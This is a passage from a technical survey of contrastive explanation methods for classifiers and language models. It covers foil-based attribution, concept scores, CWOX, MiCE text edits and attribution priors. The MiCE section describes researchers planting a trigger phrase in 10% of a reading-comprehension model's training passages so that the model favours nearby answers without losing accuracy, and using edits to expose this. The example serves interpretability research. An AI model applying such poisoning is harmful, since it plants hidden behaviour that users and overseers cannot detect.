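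Jacovi and colleagues found the same pattern in a classifier that assigns short biographies to 27 professions. They measured how far the projection alone shifted the predicted probabilities, using a symmetric version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical predictions. For biographies classified as attorney, the shift was 2.195 with paralegal as the foil and 0.528 with DJ. The evidence that separates an attorney from a paralegal is apparently too narrow to identify an attorney among all 27 professions.

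### Word overlap and gender as cues

As a check, Jacovi and colleagues inserted artificial tokens that gave away the label, and their method found them. They then studied natural language inference, where a classifier decides whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither (neutral). Such classifiers tend to predict entailment when all the content words of the second sentence also appear in the first. Removing this overlap concept gave a $\delta$ of 0.433 for entailment against neutral, but only 0.006 for entailment against contradiction, so word overlap helps the classifier choose entailment over neutral but hardly affects its choice between entailment and contradiction. This may be because 30% of the pairs with full overlap in the evaluation data are contradictions and only 7% are neutral.

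In the biographies, the gender concept had its largest effect on the choice between paralegal and attorney, with a $\delta$ of 0.804. Men make up 9% of the paralegals in the dataset and 62% of the attorneys. The next largest effect, for professor and teacher, was 0.225. The pairs with the largest effects tended to be similar jobs with different proportions of men, so gender helped the classifier most where the rest of the text did less to distinguish the jobs. A discriminative cue can therefore be one that a developer would not want the classifier to use.

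The value of 0.804 may overstate how much the classifier relies on gender. Most of the paralegals are women, so directions that predict gender may also help predict the profession, and the intervention removes all of these directions. When Jacovi and colleagues masked only names and pronouns, the average $\delta$ for paralegal against attorney was 0.105, still about nine times the value for the next foil, accountant. Masking may miss other words that reveal gender, so the two figures are hard to compare.

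### Contrasting one next word with another

A language model that predicts the next word is a classifier with tens of thousands of classes, one for each token in its vocabulary. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) gives the example "Can you stop the dog from", which OpenAI's GPT-2 continues with "barking". Ordinary attribution usually gives the highest score to the last word before the prediction, here "from". That word rules out most of the vocabulary, since a verb after "from" must end in "-ing", just as "alarm" rules out most of the 77 intents. When the explanation contrasts "barking" with the foil "crying", the top word is "dog", and when the foil is "walking", it is "stop".

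Yin and Neubig adapt three attribution methods. Let $q_t$ and $q_f$ be the model's outputs for the target and foil tokens, $x_i$ the embedding of input token $i$, and $x_{\neg i}$ the input with that embedding set to zero.

| Method | Contrastive score of token $i$ |
|---|---|
| Gradient norm | $\lVert \nabla_{x_i}(q_t - q_f) \rVert_1$ |
| Gradient × input | $\nabla_{x_i}(q_t - q_f) \cdot x_i$ |
| Erasure | $(q_t(x) - q_t(x_{\neg i})) - (q_f(x) - q_f(x_{\neg i}))$ |

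Later work on language models adopted these definitions, including *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) and *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024). The second paper summarises the approach as the target's attribution minus the foil's. This is exact for erasure and gradient × input, but for the gradient norm, one has to subtract the gradients before taking the norm, which sums absolute values. For example, if the gradients are (3, −1) for the target and (1, 1) for the foil, the contrastive norm is 4, but subtracting the separate norms gives 4 − 2 = 2. The norm also has no sign, so it can't show whether a word favours the target or the foil.

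To test the scores, Yin and Neubig used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself". Grammar determines which earlier word should decide the choice, here "Katherine". They ranked the words by each method's scores and averaged the inverse rank of the first such word, so 1 means the method always ranked such a word first. On sentences that test gender agreement, the contrastive version raised the average on GPT-2 from 0.468 to 0.791 for gradient × input and from 0.764 to 0.964 for erasure. Random scores got 0.718, so ordinary gradient × input did worse than chance.

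With GPT-2, contrastive explanations scored worse than ordinary ones when the deciding word came directly before the prediction. In "Phillip was lifting this mouse", for example, the word "this" rules out "mice". On such sentences, the score for gradient × input fell from 0.984 to 0.507, and the score for erasure fell from 0.628 to 0.352, below the 0.437 for random scores. Ordinary gradient × input favours the preceding word whatever the reason for the prediction, so its near-perfect score here is weak evidence of its quality. That bias doesn't explain the fall for erasure, though, and with GPT-Neo, a similar model, contrastive erasure did better than ordinary erasure on the same sentences. For most methods, the contrast helped more the further the deciding word was from the prediction.

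Yin and Neubig also grouped foils by their explanations. When the target was "black", other colours formed one group and words for nationality or race formed another. The model apparently uses different parts of the context to tell "black" from "green" than to tell "black" from "Asian", and a single explanation of "black" would mix these parts together.

### Guessing the model's next word

Yin and Neubig then tested whether contrastive explanations help people predict what the model will do. Ten graduate students in machine learning saw the beginning of a sentence and two possible next words, and guessed which one GPT-2 considered more likely. The 20 word pairs included easily confused words such as "summer" and "winter". GPT-2 was right in half the sentences, so the students could not do well just by choosing the correct word. They gave 4,000 answers in total.

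| Explanation shown | Correct guesses (%) | GPT-2 right (%) | GPT-2 wrong (%) | Rated useful (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.38 | 74.50 | 48.25 | – |
| Gradient × input | 64.00 | 78.25 | 49.75 | 62.12 |
| Contrastive gradient × input | 65.62 | 79.00 | 52.25 | 63.88 |
| Erasure | 63.12 | 79.00 | 47.25 | 46.50 |
| Contrastive erasure | 64.62 | 77.00 | 52.25 | 64.88 |

The contrast added about 1.5 percentage points to the accuracy of the guesses. A statistical model that allowed for differences between students and word pairs gave the same estimate, with a p-value of 0.050, at the usual threshold for significance. In the raw percentages, the gain comes from the sentences that GPT-2 got wrong, but in the statistical model, the effect is significant only for the sentences that GPT-2 got right. Even with a contrastive explanation, the students did little better than chance when GPT-2 was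 wrong, which is when a developer would most want an explanation.

The students' opinions changed more than their accuracy. They rated 65% of the contrastive erasure explanations useful, compared with 47% of the ordinary ones.

### Evidence against a difference in text classification

In *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023) tested the claim that contrastive explanations are closer to how people explain decisions. They asked crowdworkers to mark the words in 100 biographies that supported the stated occupation, which was psychologist, surgeon, nurse, dentist or physician. In one version of the task, the crowdworkers marked words that explained why the person was, for example, a nurse, and in the other, why the person was a nurse rather than a physician. Three people annotated each biography, and the researchers kept the words that a majority had marked.

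People marked 4 words on average when asked the contrastive question, compared with 8 when the question named no alternative. In one surgeon's biography, they marked "medical degree" only for the non-contrastive question. The theory of contrastive explanation predicts that people will leave out this shared keyword, because physicians also have medical degrees.

By other measures, the two sets of human answers were much alike. Eberle and colleagues measured agreement between answers to the two versions of the question using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It ranged from 0.4 to 0.73 depending on the occupation, similar to the agreement among people who had answered the same question. They conclude that people do not necessarily explain contrastively by default. The shorter answers still suggest that people take a foil into account when the question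 names one.

Eberle and colleagues trained three sizes each of RoBERTa, GPT-2 and T5, which writes its answer as text. They explained the predictions of all nine models with layer-wise relevance propagation, gradient × input and the gradient norm, using either the predicted class's logit or its margin over a foil. They compared the logit and margin explanations by rank correlation, where 1 means that both rank the words in the same order. A second dataset had eight classes of animals, such as birds and insects.

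| Model | Medical occupations | Animal classes |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.88 to 0.93 | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| GPT-2 | 0.74 to 0.78 | 0.70 to 0.86 |
| T5 | 0.38 to 0.62 | 0.54 to 0.79 |

Ordinary and contrastive explanations also matched the human answers about equally well. In most comparisons on the biographies, switching either the human question or the model explanation from ordinary to contrastive changed the agreement by at most 0.06. For physicians, the hardest occupation for both people and models, the ordinary model explanations agreed better with the human answers. This is some evidence against the expected benefit of contrastive explanations, which should help most with a class that has few keywords of its own.

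### When contrast changes little

Contrastive and ordinary explanations of RoBERTa were almost identical on two datasets that label sentiment as positive or negative, with an agreement of 0.99 on the first. Eberle and colleagues suggest that with two classes, an explanation of one already accounts for the other. This fits the earlier point that plain gradient descent leaves the sum of a feature's last-layer weights unchanged. If that sum starts near zero, the margin between the two classes is about twice the target's logit, so all the scores roughly double and their order stays the same.

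With more classes, contrasting the target with a foil still changes the explanation little if each class has its own keywords. If a word occurs in a share $s$ of the target's examples and in no other class, then by the earlier formula for the first training step, its weight to the target grows in proportion to $s(1 - 1/K)$ with $K$ classes, and its effect on the margin grows in proportion to $s$. The ratio of the two is the same for every such word, so the explanations with and without contrast rank these words in the same order. Only words that also occur in the foil's examples change places.

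The medical biographies partly fit this description. Annotators marked specialised words such as "dental" and "surgery" in every biography of a dentist or surgeon. The most general words for physicians, "medical" and "medicine", appeared in only half of the physicians' biographies. The eight animal classes probably differ even more clearly in vocabulary.

T5 chooses a label from its whole vocabulary, which may be why its two kinds of explanation differ most. Much of the evidence for "nurse" as an output may only rule out tokens that are not occupations, a role similar to that of the word "from" in the barking example. Subtracting the foil's score removes that evidence. Eberle and colleagues conclude that contrast is particularly useful for models that generate text.

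Rank correlation also understates a change at the top of the list. If the top word in a 60-word text drops to last place and all the others move up one, the correlation is still 0.90. The values for RoBERTa therefore can't rule out that the contrast removed one important shared keyword from many biographies. For the comparison with human answers, Eberle and colleagues used only each model's highest-scoring words, taking as many as people had marked, so this objection doesn't apply. But that comparison ignores the order of those words, so it wouldn't detect two important words changing places.

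Eberle and colleagues observe that contrastive explanations seem to focus on more specific terms when classes, such as dentist and surgeon, share features. In a nurse's biography, the top word changed from "worked" in the ordinary explanation to "abortion" in the contrastive one. But they chose this example by hand, and they also report that dentists and surgeons have clear keywords of their own.

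The two kinds of explanation were more alike when the model was more certain, with a correlation of 0.6 to 0.73 for RoBERTa under relevance propagation. Contrast therefore changes the explanation most in close decisions, where confusable classes matter. The researchers caution that results could differ on datasets with hundreds of labels, many close in meaning. They didn't test Banking77 or any other intent dataset.

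### Failures of large language models

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, use contrast to find out why language models fail on common benchmarks. Most of the failures they study come from Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model from Alibaba, on tests of instruction following (IFEval), mathematics (MATH) and programming (EvalPlus). The failures on GAIA2, where a model works through long tasks with software tools and the input averages 12,374 tokens, come from a larger version with 4 billion parameters.

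A benchmark marks a whole answer as wrong, so the researchers first had to find a single decision to explain:

- **The target** is the first token at which the answer leaves a correct path. Four large language models each proposed one, and people checked the proposals on which at least two agreed.
- **The foil** is the highest-ranked alternative that puts the answer back on a correct path when substituted for the target. Tan and colleagues looked among the model's ten most likely tokens, then among those of a stronger model, and chose a token by hand if neither list had one.
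- **The margin** between them had to exceed 1, so that the model considered the wrong token at least 2.7 times as probable as the foil.

Few failures met all these conditions.

| Benchmark | Failures collected | Usable for attribution |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 265 | 20.8% |
| GAIA2 | 300 | 17.0% |
| MATH | 91 | 40.7% |
| EvalPlus | 270 | 19.6% |

That leaves about 196 of 926 failures. On IFEval and GAIA2, the most common obstacle was the lack of a suitable foil. An intent classifier does not have this problem because the correct intent can serve as the foil.

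For each usable failure, Tan and colleagues attributed the margin to the input tokens with a version of layer-wise relevance propagation adapted to transformers. In one case, Qwen3-0.6B was asked to write a travel plan for Japan in a Shakespearean style without commas, but it put a comma after "In the land of thy golden halls". With "and" as the foil, the word "commas" in the instruction should have counted against the comma. It did in Qwen3-4B but not in Qwen3-0.6B. Giving too little weight to a relevant word was the most common failure on all four benchmarks.

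The heat maps showed the cause of most usable failures on IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus. They worked less well in mathematics, where many errors remained unexplained even after the researchers traced relevance through the model's layers. In a more detailed analysis of 57 failures from the three benchmarks other than GAIA2, the heat maps left 23 unexplained. If the same proportion held for all usable failures, heat maps would explain roughly one in eight of the original 926 failures.

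Judging whether a heat map explains a failure is partly subjective. Two annotators agreed on 71% of the IFEval cases, 50% of the MATH cases and 47% of the EvalPlus cases before they discussed their criteria, and on 88% of a set of EvalPlus cases afterwards. A masking test gives more objective support. In 60 failures, masking the highest-scoring input tokens always made the model drop the wrong token, and this took 1.7 masked tokens on average. When plain gradients were used to score the tokens, masking took 3.7 tokens and worked in 96.7% of cases. The test doesn't require the model to choose the right token instead.

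The choice of foil changed some of the top supporting tokens. Tan and colleagues tried three other foils for each of 12 failures, and on average 7.5 of the top ten tokens stayed the same. They compared ways of calculating relevance but left out ordinary attribution of the wrong token alone, so it is unclear how much of their success depends on the contrast.

### How a word relates to each label

A contrastive score can identify "check" as the word that favours query_alarm over set_alarm without showing what connects it to either intent. Battogtokh and colleagues criticise methods that look only for the most distinguishing word for this reason. SemLa, the tool they used to trace the "card" confusion, instead compares two labels by linking each word to example requests from both.

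SemLa was developed over about a year with six specialists in language processing from industry and universities. Its developers first planned a simple display of word importance, but decided that a single measure could give a false impression, so they showed several side by side. They added the comparison of labels because even several importance scores are too coarse to explain a choice between similar classes. SemLa also places the requests for all labels on one map, which helps users find confusable classes without checking every pair. The specialists gave positive feedback in interviews, but this doesn't measure whether the links help people find the causes of errors faster or more accurately.

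SemLa builds on the group's earlier work on intent recognition, which linked words in a request to words in the intent's name. The researchers trained BERT to read a request together with the name of one intent and score how well they match. The links come from the model's attention weights, which control how much each word draws on the others. In "check my alarm", "check" would ideally link to "query", while "alarm" would link to the same word in both set_alarm and query_alarm, showing that the two names share it.

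The researchers tested whether simple rules applied to the links could identify which of two intents the model had scored higher. The best rule was right 89.1% of the time on average for misclassified requests from Banking77, HWU64 and CLINC150, where it chose between the predicted and the correct intent. It was right 97.8% of the time on the full test sets, which used a similarly named intent as the foil for each correctly classified request. The rules worked better when the model was more confident, so the links are least reliable in close decisions. The method also depends on informative intent names and must run the model once for every intent, or 77 times for each Banking77 request.

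## Contrasts drawn with concepts, label groups and edited inputs

A contrastive heat map shows where the evidence for one class over another lies, but not what that evidence is. If the map highlights a bird's wing, the cue may be the wing's colour, shape or markings. A score for a word has the same limit. "Set" is a command in "set an alarm" and part of a question in "which alarms have I set", but the score for "set" doesn't show which use the classifier responded to.

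Maps for a single class reveal even less. *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (Zhang, Yin and Lee, 2025) gives the example of a network that recognises a Laysan albatross in one case and mistakes it for a frigatebird in another. Both maps cover the bird, so neither shows which part of it led to the right or wrong answer.

### Scoring concepts instead of pixels

One remedy is to score larger patterns that the network has learned, called concepts. Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, extract ten concepts for each class. They pass images or crops through the network and record the activations in its penultimate layer as a matrix $A$, with one row per crop and one column per unit. Non-negative matrix factorisation then approximates $A$ by the product of two smaller matrices that contain no negative numbers:

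$$A \approx U W^\top$$

Each column of $W$ is a concept, a pattern of units that tend to be active together. Each row of $U$ gives the amounts of the ten concepts in one crop. No entry is negative, so the method builds every activation by adding concepts, which cannot cancel each other out.

For a new image, the researchers find the amounts $u$ that best reproduce its activations. They then apply Integrated Gradients to the logit margin, with the ten amounts as the input and zero of every concept as the baseline. If the rest of the network is linear, the score of concept $i$ simplifies to

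$$\mathrm{CCI}_i = u_i\,(v_t \cdot w_i) - u_i\,(v_f \cdot w_i)$$

where $w_i$ is the concept's column of $W$, and $v_t$ and $v_f$ are the classifier's weights for the target and the foil. The first term is the concept's effect on the target's logit, and the second subtracts its effect on the foil's logit.

Visser and colleagues show both terms alongside the total. A concept that raises both logits equally has a total of 0, as does one that affects neither, but the separate terms distinguish the two cases.

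Their main example is a ResNet50 image classifier that often confuses beagles with English foxhounds. Concept 9 is important for "beagle" in the ordinary ranking but matters much less for choosing between the two breeds. Concept 2 comes from the beagle's set of concepts, but its strongly negative contrastive score means that it favours the foxhound. Someone who saw only ordinary importance scores might take Concept 2 as evidence for a beagle.

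Several of the important concepts raise the logits of both the beagle and the foxhound, so their effects partly cancel in the margin. The same ten concepts separate the beagle more clearly from the Rhodesian ridgeback, a breed the network confuses with it less often. Several of them raise the beagle's logit while barely raising the ridgeback's, or even lowering it slightly. This may help explain why the network confuses beagles with foxhounds more often, since fewer of its concepts distinguish those two breeds.

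The concepts have numbers and example crops instead of names, so a person still has to work out what each one depicts. They also come from one class at a time, so a beagle concept has no direct counterpart among the foxhound concepts.

### How well the concept scores predict the margin

To test the rankings, Visser and colleagues removed the two top-ranked concepts from an image's activations and measured the change in the margin. Across 202 pairs of ImageNet classes, this moved the margin in the expected direction more than removing randomly chosen concepts did. The gain over ordinary concept importance was clear mainly for concepts that support the foil.

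Contrastive concept scores can outperform an ordinary ranking more easily in that comparison, because an ordinary ranking isn't designed to find evidence for the foil. A concept that strongly favours beagle over foxhound is often an important beagle concept, so the two rankings may well both place it highly. Contrastive scores may therefore add little for someone who only wants the strongest evidence for the predicted class.

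The researchers also checked whether the top two concepts affect only the choice between the two classes. They compared the change in the margin, $\Delta_{\text{fine}}$, with the change in a broader contrast, such as all dogs against everything else, $\Delta_{\text{group}}$:

$$S = \frac{\Delta_{\text{fine}}}{\Delta_{\text{fine}} + \Delta_{\text{group}}}$$

The published formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero. If changing the two concepts shifts the margin by 1 and the dog contrast by 3, the score is 0.25. For beagle and foxhound, the score was lower when the broader group was dogs or carnivores than when it was a wider category. The concepts that best distinguished the breeds also carried evidence that the animal was a dog, so extracting concepts had not fully separated shared from discriminative evidence.

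In tests on 12 target classes, the score tended to rise as the foil became less similar to the target. Visser and colleagues take this as a sign that the method captures meaningful differences between classes. But the score would probably rise for less carefully chosen concepts too, because almost any change to the evidence for a dog would greatly change the margin between a beagle and a vehicle.

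### Discarding shared concepts altogether

*Toward Simple and Robust Contrastive Explanations for Image Classification* (2025) describes a coarser way to remove shared evidence. For a picture of a teapot, the method finds the most similar picture of a vase, lists the concepts relevant to each picture's classification, and discards any concept on both lists. The resulting explanation is that the first picture shows a teapot because it contains certain concepts and lacks others.

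These explanations can be long. The researchers ranked the concepts by relevance and split them into four bands, each holding a quarter of the total relevance. The median explanation had about 17 concepts in the top band and about 100 in the bottom band. They conclude that more relevant concepts give simpler explanations. This result follows largely from how they defined the bands, because a few strong concepts make up as much relevance as many weak ones.

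A method that discards every shared concept can also leave the cause of an error out of its explanation. In the earlier example of a request for a spare card, it would omit "card", which supported both intents but supported the wrong one more.

### Explaining a group of labels before its members

*Two-Stage Holistic and Contrastive Explanation of Image Classification* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduces CWOX (contrastive whole-output explanation), a method that explains all the top labels for an image instead of just the first. CWOX keeps shared evidence in the explanation but shows it in a separate heat map.

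CWOX first identifies which labels the classifier confuses. It runs the classifier on the training images, treats each image's top labels as a short document, and groups labels that often occur together. Hare and wood rabbit form one group, while computer mouse and keyboard form another because they often appear in the same picture, although they look nothing alike. Because the groups reflect the classifier's behaviour, they can differ from a dictionary's categories. For example, screwdriver and syringe are far apart in WordNet, the word database behind ImageNet's classes, but close together in CWOX's label tree.

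In one photograph, a ResNet50 gives cello a probability of 0.839, acoustic guitar 0.081, banjo 0.036, violin 0.021 and electric guitar 0.008. CWOX puts cello and violin in one group and the other three in another. It treats a group $C$ as a single class with the logit

$$z_C = \log \sum_{c \in C} e^{z_c}$$

The first stage subtracts the other groups' heat map from each group's map and sets negative values to zero. In this example, the evidence for cello or violin is on the right of the picture and the evidence for the other instruments is on the left. The second stage compares the labels within each group, looking only at the region the first stage highlighted. The bottom of the instrument's body favours cello, and the middle of the strings favours violin.

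Comparing cello with all the other labels at once would mix these two questions. If the maps come from the gradient of the combined logit, violin gets only 14% of the weight, which is its share of the four other labels' total probability. Most of the explanation would then concern guitars and a banjo in another part of the picture.

The same procedure would work on "check my alarm", with the two alarm intents as a group. Removing "alarm" lowers the group's logit by 4, and removing "check" lowers it by 1.4, so "alarm" ranks highest in the first stage. The second stage, the pairwise contrast, credits only "check". The user learns that "alarm" led the classifier to the alarm intents and that "check" determined which of the two it predicted.

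However, restricting the second stage to what the first stage highlighted can hide a cue. If "which" favours query_alarm only by lowering the logit of set_alarm, it also lowers the group's logit, so the first stage would discard the word and the second would never evaluate it.

### Testing CWOX on pixels and people

Xie and colleagues tested CWOX on 10,000 ImageNet images with two networks. They made the underlying maps with Grad-CAM and with RISE, which hides random parts of an image and records the effect on the output. They then deleted the most strongly highlighted pixels and tracked

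$$p_c\,(1 - p_{C'})$$

where $c$ is the label and $C'$ is the rest of its group. This value should fall quickly if the highlighted pixels favour the label over its close rivals. The table gives the area under the resulting curve, multiplied by 1,000, so lower numbers are better. The one-stage methods compare each label with all the other top labels together.

| Heat maps | ResNet50: Grad-CAM / RISE | GoogleNet: Grad-CAM / RISE |
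|---|---|---|
| Separate map for each label | 7.54 / 5.18 | 5.93 / 3.36 |
| One stage, subtracting the rivals' map | 7.19 / 4.65 | 5.37 / 3.12 |
| One stage, multiplying by the inverse of the rivals' map | 7.68 / 4.96 | 6.12 / 3.24 |
| CWOX, two stages | 5.78 / 4.08 | 4.47 / 2.78 |

CWOX also did best in all four combinations on a second measure, which penalises maps that highlight a large part of the image. But these tests compare each label with the other members of its CWOX group, which is the same comparison that CWOX's second stage explains. The one-stage maps explain something else, so they were at a disadvantage.

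The human study gives stronger evidence. Sixty postgraduates on a machine-learning course and 60 first-year undergraduates with no experience of training such models looked at images and tried to match two heat maps to two confusable labels. Each person saw maps from only one method and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

| Heat maps | Postgraduates: correct / confidence | Undergraduates: correct / confidence |
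|---|---|---|
| Separate | 45% / 1.6 | 40% / 1.4 |
| One stage | 57% / 2.6 | 51% / 2.8 |
| CWOX, two stages | 83% / 3.6 | 75% / 3.4 |

Guessing would be right half the time, so the separate maps gave people no usable information about which label was which. The gain here was much larger than the 1.5 percentage points that contrastive explanations added when students guessed GPT-2's next word. But matching maps to labels, unlike that task, doesn't require predicting what the network will do.

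People can also match maps using what they already know about the objects. For example, ambulance was paired with police van, and the CWOX map for ambulance highlighted a red cross. If a network distinguished the two by an odd background feature, a map that correctly showed this would be hard to match. The study therefore measures both whether the maps differ and whether the network's cues make sense to people. It also used the one-stage method, which was the weaker of the two in the pixel test.

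### Editing a text until the prediction changes

Another way to explain a choice is to find a small change to the input that makes the classifier predict the foil. For "check my alarm", replacing "check" with "set" and keeping "alarm" would probably change the prediction from query_alarm to set_alarm. If the foil were play_music, the edit would probably have to replace "alarm".

*Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020) automates this for text. MiCE takes texts from the classifier's training data, blanks out the words with the largest gradients for a label, and trains the language model T5 to fill the gaps when given that label. T5 thus learns which wording goes with which label. To explain a prediction, MiCE gives T5 the foil's label instead, blanks out part of the text and samples 15 ways to fill the gaps. It adjusts how much it blanks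 out, keeps the three most promising versions and repeats the search until an edit changes the prediction to the foil or three rounds have passed.

MiCE succeeded for all the film reviews tested, 99% of newsgroup posts and 92% of reading-comprehension passages. On average, its edits changed 17% of the words in the reviews, 26% in the posts and 33% in the passages. Choosing the gaps at random during training led to larger edits on all three datasets.

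Some small edits exposed a weakness in the classifier, which apparently relied on a review's rating and could ignore the rest of the text. One film review praised the acting and ended with the rating "7/10". MiCE changed the rating to "4/10" and left almost everything else in place, and the prediction switched from positive to negative. Ross and colleagues then examined 902 very small edits and found that MiCE tended to replace high ratings with low ones when the target prediction was negative, and low ratings with high ones when it was positive.

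An attribution could also have highlighted "7/10", but attributions can only score what is already in the input, and the reason for a decision may be something missing from it. To show this, Ross and colleagues planted a flaw in a reading-comprehension model by putting the phrase "It is interesting to note that" before the sentence containing the correct answer in 10% of the training passages. The model learned to favour answers near the phrase, but its accuracy was 84%, the same as the original model's, so accuracy did not reveal the flaw. The phrase appeared in 17.2% of MiCE's edits. In one edit, MiCE inserted the phrase before a sentence containing "three", and the model changed its answer from "all" to "three", even though the passage still contained "all".

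When classes are easily confused, an edit can show which missing word would have changed the classifier's prediction. A heat map of "Check my alarm" can't highlight "set", because the request doesn't contain that word.

However, MiCE has not been properly tested on such classes. Ross and colleagues merged the 20 newsgroups into six broad topics, which removed the distinctions between similar groups. MiCE also uses the gradient of a single label's logit to select which words to replace, so in an alarm request it would probably start with "alarm". Using the gradient of the margin instead would direct the search to "check".

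### Swapping parts of a misclassified image

Making small edits to images is harder, because changes too small for a person to see can alter a network's prediction. Zhang, Yin and Lee avoid this by using features from real images. They start from a misclassified image and 20 correctly classified ones, and divide the network's last convolutional layer into a grid of cells.

Zhang, Yin and Lee's method scores each cell by how far the prediction falls when the features around it are suppressed. It then replaces the highest-scoring cell with a similar cell, taken from another image, that raises the probability of the correct class. Swapping stops when the network predicts the correct class or after 100 swaps. They call the scores approximate Shapley values, but each score comes from a single removal instead of an average over different removal orders.

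The explanation consists of two heat maps, one showing where features became weaker during the swaps and the other showing where they became stronger. When a network misclassified a cactus wren as a roadrunner, the first map highlighted the bird's head as the reason for the mistake, and the second highlighted its foot as the main evidence for the correct species.

Swapping the features edits the network's internal representation, and there may be no photograph that would produce the swapped features. The user also sees only the two maps, which show which parts of the bird changed but not what they changed into, so the user can't tell whether the difference is in colour, shape or markings.

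The researchers compared their maps with those of 12 other methods on bird and dog datasets by blurring or restoring the highlighted pixels. Their method did best in five of eight comparisons, and in all four that used their own measure, which gives higher scores to maps that cover a small area. All these measures concern the evidence for one class rather than the choice between similar classes.

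### Unnatural edits and equally small edits

Fluent text can still be an unlikely input. In a newsgroup post about New York sports stadiums, MiCE replaced the Giants and several other team names with "Atheists", which changed the label from recreation to "alt", a loose category that includes a group about atheism. MiCE's edits to newsgroup posts still averaged 0.97 for fluency, where 1 means that the edited text is as predictable to a language model as the original. It is hard to tell whether such an edit shows what the classifier uses on real posts or only how it reacts to strange ones.

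Several small edits can also change the same prediction while pointing to different words. Suppose that "set" adds 3 to the logit of set_alarm and nothing to that of query_alarm. Replacing "check" with "set" gives set_alarm a lead of 3. Inserting "set" and keeping "check" gives it a lead of 1, which still changes the prediction. Both edits change one word, but only the first shows that "check" mattered. A contrastive attribution would list "check" regardless of which edit was chosen.

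Ross and colleagues found signs of this in 76 film reviews that people had also edited to reverse the sentiment. The human and automatic edits were similar in size, at 15% and 18% of the words, but MiCE changed only 30% of the words that people had changed. Part of the difference may instead arise because people edited the reviews to change their true sentiment, while MiCE only had to change the classifier's prediction. MiCE's edits also aren't guaranteed to be minimal, and sometimes part of an edit may be enough to change the prediction. An exhaustive search would be too slow, since a single edit to a review takes about 15 seconds.

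Chemmengath, Azad and colleagues (2022), in *Let the CAT out of the bag*, try to choose the more informative edit when several are available. Their example is the headline "Many technologies may be a waste of time and money, researcher says", which a classifier labels as science and technology. Changing either "technologies" to "jobs" or "time" to "investment" switches the prediction to business. They consider the second edit less informative because the headline is still about technology.

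The CAT method uses separate classifiers for subtopics such as medicine, politics and cryptography. It gives priority to edits that clearly change a few subtopics, and it shows the user which subtopics each edit added or removed. On news headlines, CAT's edits changed 19% of the words on average, compared with 42% for MiCE. In a study, 38 participants were better at identifying the classifier's original label from CAT's explanations than from MiCE's.

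CAT chooses the foil itself, so it doesn't directly answer a user's question about a particular class. The headlines also had only four broad labels (world, sports, business, and science and technology), so an edit can change the prediction by changing the headline's subject. Turning query_alarm into set_alarm requires changing what the person wants done with the alarm, and the subtopics might not change at all.

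## Using attributions to train the classifier: class-aware priors

The methods described so far explain a classifier that has already finished training. Explanation-guided learning uses attributions during training. The developer first obtains an attribution prior, a set of scores for the words in each training example. The classifier then learns to predict the correct label and, at the same time, to have attributions close to the prior. A common form of the loss is

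$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{ce} + \beta\,\lVert a^p - a^s \rVert^2$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{ce}$ is the cross-entropy, $a^p$ contains the prior's word scores, $a^s$ contains the classifier's own attributions, and $\beta$ sets how much the match between them counts.

The label on "check my alarm" identifies the correct intent but not the word that matters. A prior with a high score for "check" provides that information directly, which should help most when examples are scarce. But an automatic attribution method may give the high score to "alarm" instead. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* warns that training on such priors could amplify errors between confusable classes, and proposes a prior that takes the other classes into account.

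### Priors written by people

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, used a negative kind of prior. A person marks the features that should not matter, and the loss penalises the gradient at those features:

$$\lambda_1 \sum_{n,d}\Bigl(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log p_{nk}\Bigr)^2$$

Here $A_{nd}$ is 1 if the network should ignore feature $d$ of example $n$, and $p_{nk}$ is the probability of class $k$. The loss penalises irrelevant features instead of rewarding relevant ones because nobody knows in advance how large a relevant feature's gradient should be.

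In one experiment, each picture of a handwritten digit had a grey square in a corner. The square's shade indicated the digit in the training set but was random in the test set. The network's test accuracy was 55%, compared with 96% on ordinary digits. Penalising attribution to the squares during training raised accuracy to the same level as on ordinary digits.

The penalty sums the log probabilities of all classes, so it can train a network to ignore a feature altogether but not to ignore it only for one particular choice. The network should ignore "alarm" only when choosing between the alarm intents, because the word is useless there but rules out most other intents. The paper mentions class-specific penalties as a natural extension that it did not explore.

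Another of its experiments shows that a prior can do harm. In a set of tiny images, either of two rules could separate the two classes, one about the four corner pixels and the other about three pixels at the top. When the penalty covered everything except the corners, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples, instead of almost 10,000. When the penalty covered only the corners, accuracy was lower than with ordinary training until the training set was large enough. The rule about the top pixels may be harder to learn. Something similar could happen with intents, where the discriminative cue varies more in wording than the shared keyword does.

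*Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification* (Liu and Avci, 2019) sets target values for the Integrated Gradients scores of chosen words. The paper's toxic-comment classifier gave "I am gay" a toxicity probability of 0.915. After training with a target of 0 for words that name identity groups, the probability was 0.141, and accuracy on ordinary comments did not fall. In a second experiment, setting a target of 1 for a list of toxic words greatly improved accuracy when the classifier had only 1% or 5% of the 95,692 training comments. The benefit shrank with more data because the classifier learned to rely on those words even without the targets.

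Their loss allows a separate target for each class, so a developer could in principle require "check" to count towards query_alarm and not set_alarm. But they tested it only on two classes, toxic and non-toxic, and people had to write the word lists.

Other researchers doubt that matching attributions reliably changes what a model learns. *Learning Explainable Models Using Attribution Priors* (Erion et al., 2020) found earlier methods of this kind ineffective and proposed a different attribution method to use instead. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) argues that many attributions are too unreliable to be a good training signal.

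### How CAP scores words

Class-Aware Attribution Prior (CAP), the method proposed in *Hybrid Attribution Priors*, obtains its scores from a large language model, so nobody has to mark words by hand. For each training request, it works as follows:

1. It puts the request into a prompt together with instructions for the task and the full list of labels.
2. It makes 100 copies of the request with some words masked. Some copies lack a single word, and others lack a random set of two or more, up to about half the request.
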